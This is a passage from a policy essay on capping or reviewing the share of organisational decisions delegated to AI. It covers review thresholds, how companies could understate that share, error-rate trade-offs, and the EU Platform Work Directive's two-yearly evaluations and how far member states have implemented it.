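A company also has to measure often enough to notice the crossing in time. On this curve, the share would have passed 14.5% in July, between the two readings. By the August reading, 50% would have been less than two months away. Even with monthly readings, the company could detect the crossing almost a month late, so it would have to set the threshold at about 8.6% to be sure of having three months left before the share reaches 50%.

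These numbers shouldn't go into a policy, because two data points are too few to show how the share is growing. A straight line through them rises by 12.5 percentage points in three months, so the review could start at 37.5%. If the share itself grew exponentially, the review would have to start at 9.8%. Anthropic also reported only that February's share was below 1%. If it was 0.5%, the odds calculation gives a starting point of 10.7% instead of 14.5%. The share might also level off at 30% because the remaining tasks are harder to hand over, in which case the review would never have been urgent.

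More frequent measurements would help distinguish these curves. Freezing AI's authority during the review would help more, because the company would no longer need to predict how fast the share would grow. It could start the review at 40% and take three months or six.

### Staying under the limit on paper

An organisation can lower AI's measured share of its decisions without taking any back from AI. Suppose a company makes 1,000 consequential decisions a year, of which AI makes 600, and has promised a review if AI's share reaches 50%. In every row of this table, AI settles the same 600 matters.

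| What the company does | AI decisions counted | All decisions counted | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Splits each human decision into two | 600 | 1,400 | 43% |
| Relabels 200 AI decisions as advice that an employee approves | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Adds 600 trivial human decisions, such as orders for stationery | 600 | 1,600 | 37.5% |

Weighting decisions by value means that splitting a 20,000-euro claim in two doesn't change the total, and that decisions about stationery barely affect it. But decisions without a price, such as whom to hire, still need weights, and the company will argue for ones that suit it. Fixing the list of decision types before measuring starts, and having an outsider approve any changes, would limit such arguments.

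Relabelling AI decisions as advice is harder to prevent. A regulator can count every decision that AI makes or supports, but that figure approaches 100% and stops being informative once most employees use AI for something. It would be better to publish both that figure and the share of decisions that AI makes alone. If the share it makes alone drops from 60% to 40% while the combined share stays the same, the regulator should look at what employees are doing in the reclassified decisions.

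The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) could help with that inspection. It is for EU institutions, but *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, also recommends it to companies as a concrete way to assess whether human oversight can work when a system affects individuals.

Koessler and colleagues expect companies to produce artificially low risk estimates if a high one would delay a decision. Besides outside verification, they suggest dividing an estimate among several assessors. For the delegation share, one person could list the decisions, another could set the weights, and a third could judge AI's role in a sample of cases. None of them would see the total, so they would find it hard to keep it just below the threshold.

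An organisation shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the rule applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide this themselves. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders saw little evidence that companies had complied and couldn't tell how many were required to.

### The case against any threshold

A limit on AI's share of decisions applies regardless of how good the decisions are. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, and employees get 5% of them wrong while AI gets 2% wrong. If a limit keeps AI at 60%, employees decide the other 4,000 claims and make 200 mistakes, where AI would have made 80. The limit therefore leads to 120 more wrong decisions a year. Human decisions can also be less fair if some offices are much harsher than others on the same kind of claim.

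The agency gets some protection in return. Suppose that in a bad year, a flaw in the AI makes it get 20% of claims wrong, and nobody notices until the year is over. The employees' 4,000 claims then produce 200 mistakes instead of 800, so the limit prevents 600. With these numbers, it reduces mistakes overall only if more than one year in six is a bad one. An agency that could find such flaws within a month would have much less reason for a limit. (The calculation ignores the value of keeping people who can do the work, which is hard to count in mistakes.)

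This objection is strong against a fixed cap but weaker against a compulsory review, because the reviewers can look at the error rates and let AI take over the remaining claims. Employees still keep making the extra mistakes until the review ends. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for risk, in which a stricter level misses fewer real dangers but causes more false alarms. An agency whose decisions are easy to reverse can set a more lenient level than one that removes children from their families.

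A threshold can also give false comfort. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides organisations into two groups. If the threshold is 50%, managers may treat anything below it as permitted, even though nothing important changes between 49% and 51%.

Competition is the most serious practical problem. If one insurer freezes its use of AI and its rivals don't, it may lose customers to cheaper policies, and AI will then decide more of the market's claims despite the freeze. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem in how companies estimate risk. If each company counts only the risk it adds beyond what its competitors will create regardless, all of them can behave recklessly and blame one another.

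The objection about competition matters more for some organisations than for others. It hardly applies to tax authorities and courts, which have no competitors. A national law can hold all the insurers in a country to the same level, but it helps much less with AI developers, whose rivals may be abroad.

### Reviews by calendar

An organisation can avoid choosing a level by reviewing its delegation at fixed intervals. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 takes this approach for apps that organise work, such as food delivery and taxi apps. These platforms have an estimated 43 million workers in the EU, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

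At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions by its automated systems affect the people who work through it, and it must involve the workers' representatives. The duty covers decisions "taken or supported by" the systems, so calling the decisions advice doesn't exempt the platform. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed somebody's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions, including, if appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it.

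Besides its scheduled requirements, the directive makes platforms inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce these systems or substantially change their use. The representatives can bring in an expert, whom the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. However good the software is, people must make some decisions, including suspending an account or ending a contract.

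It also protects the employees who oversee the systems. They must have the training and authority to overrule a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This partly answers Mowshowitz's worry that overseers who argue with the AI will expect to lose their jobs, but the protection doesn't help an overseer who can't tell that the AI is wrong.

No numerical threshold triggers these evaluations, so a platform can't postpone them by staying below one. But the platform evaluates itself, and it has to assess the effects of individual decisions rather than how much it has delegated overall. It could automate almost everything except the reserved decisions and still pass every evaluation. Two years is also a long time, given how fast Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew.

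The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due on 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the rules. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports that unions warned some governments planned to weaken existing labour laws.

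The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. It can take countries that fail to do so to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay over a separate directive on whistleblowers. Human Rights Watch thinks some governments may be waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

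Scheduled reviews can also be combined with a threshold that triggers an earlier one. An insurer, for example, could review its use of AI every two years, or sooner if AI's share of decisions rises by ten percentage points. If managers kept the measured share down by relabelling decisions, they would delay the review by two years at most.

The Commission has to review the directive by 2 December 2029. By then, platforms in the four countries that met the deadline should have finished at least one evaluation, and it should be possible to see whether any of them changed or switched off a system as a result.
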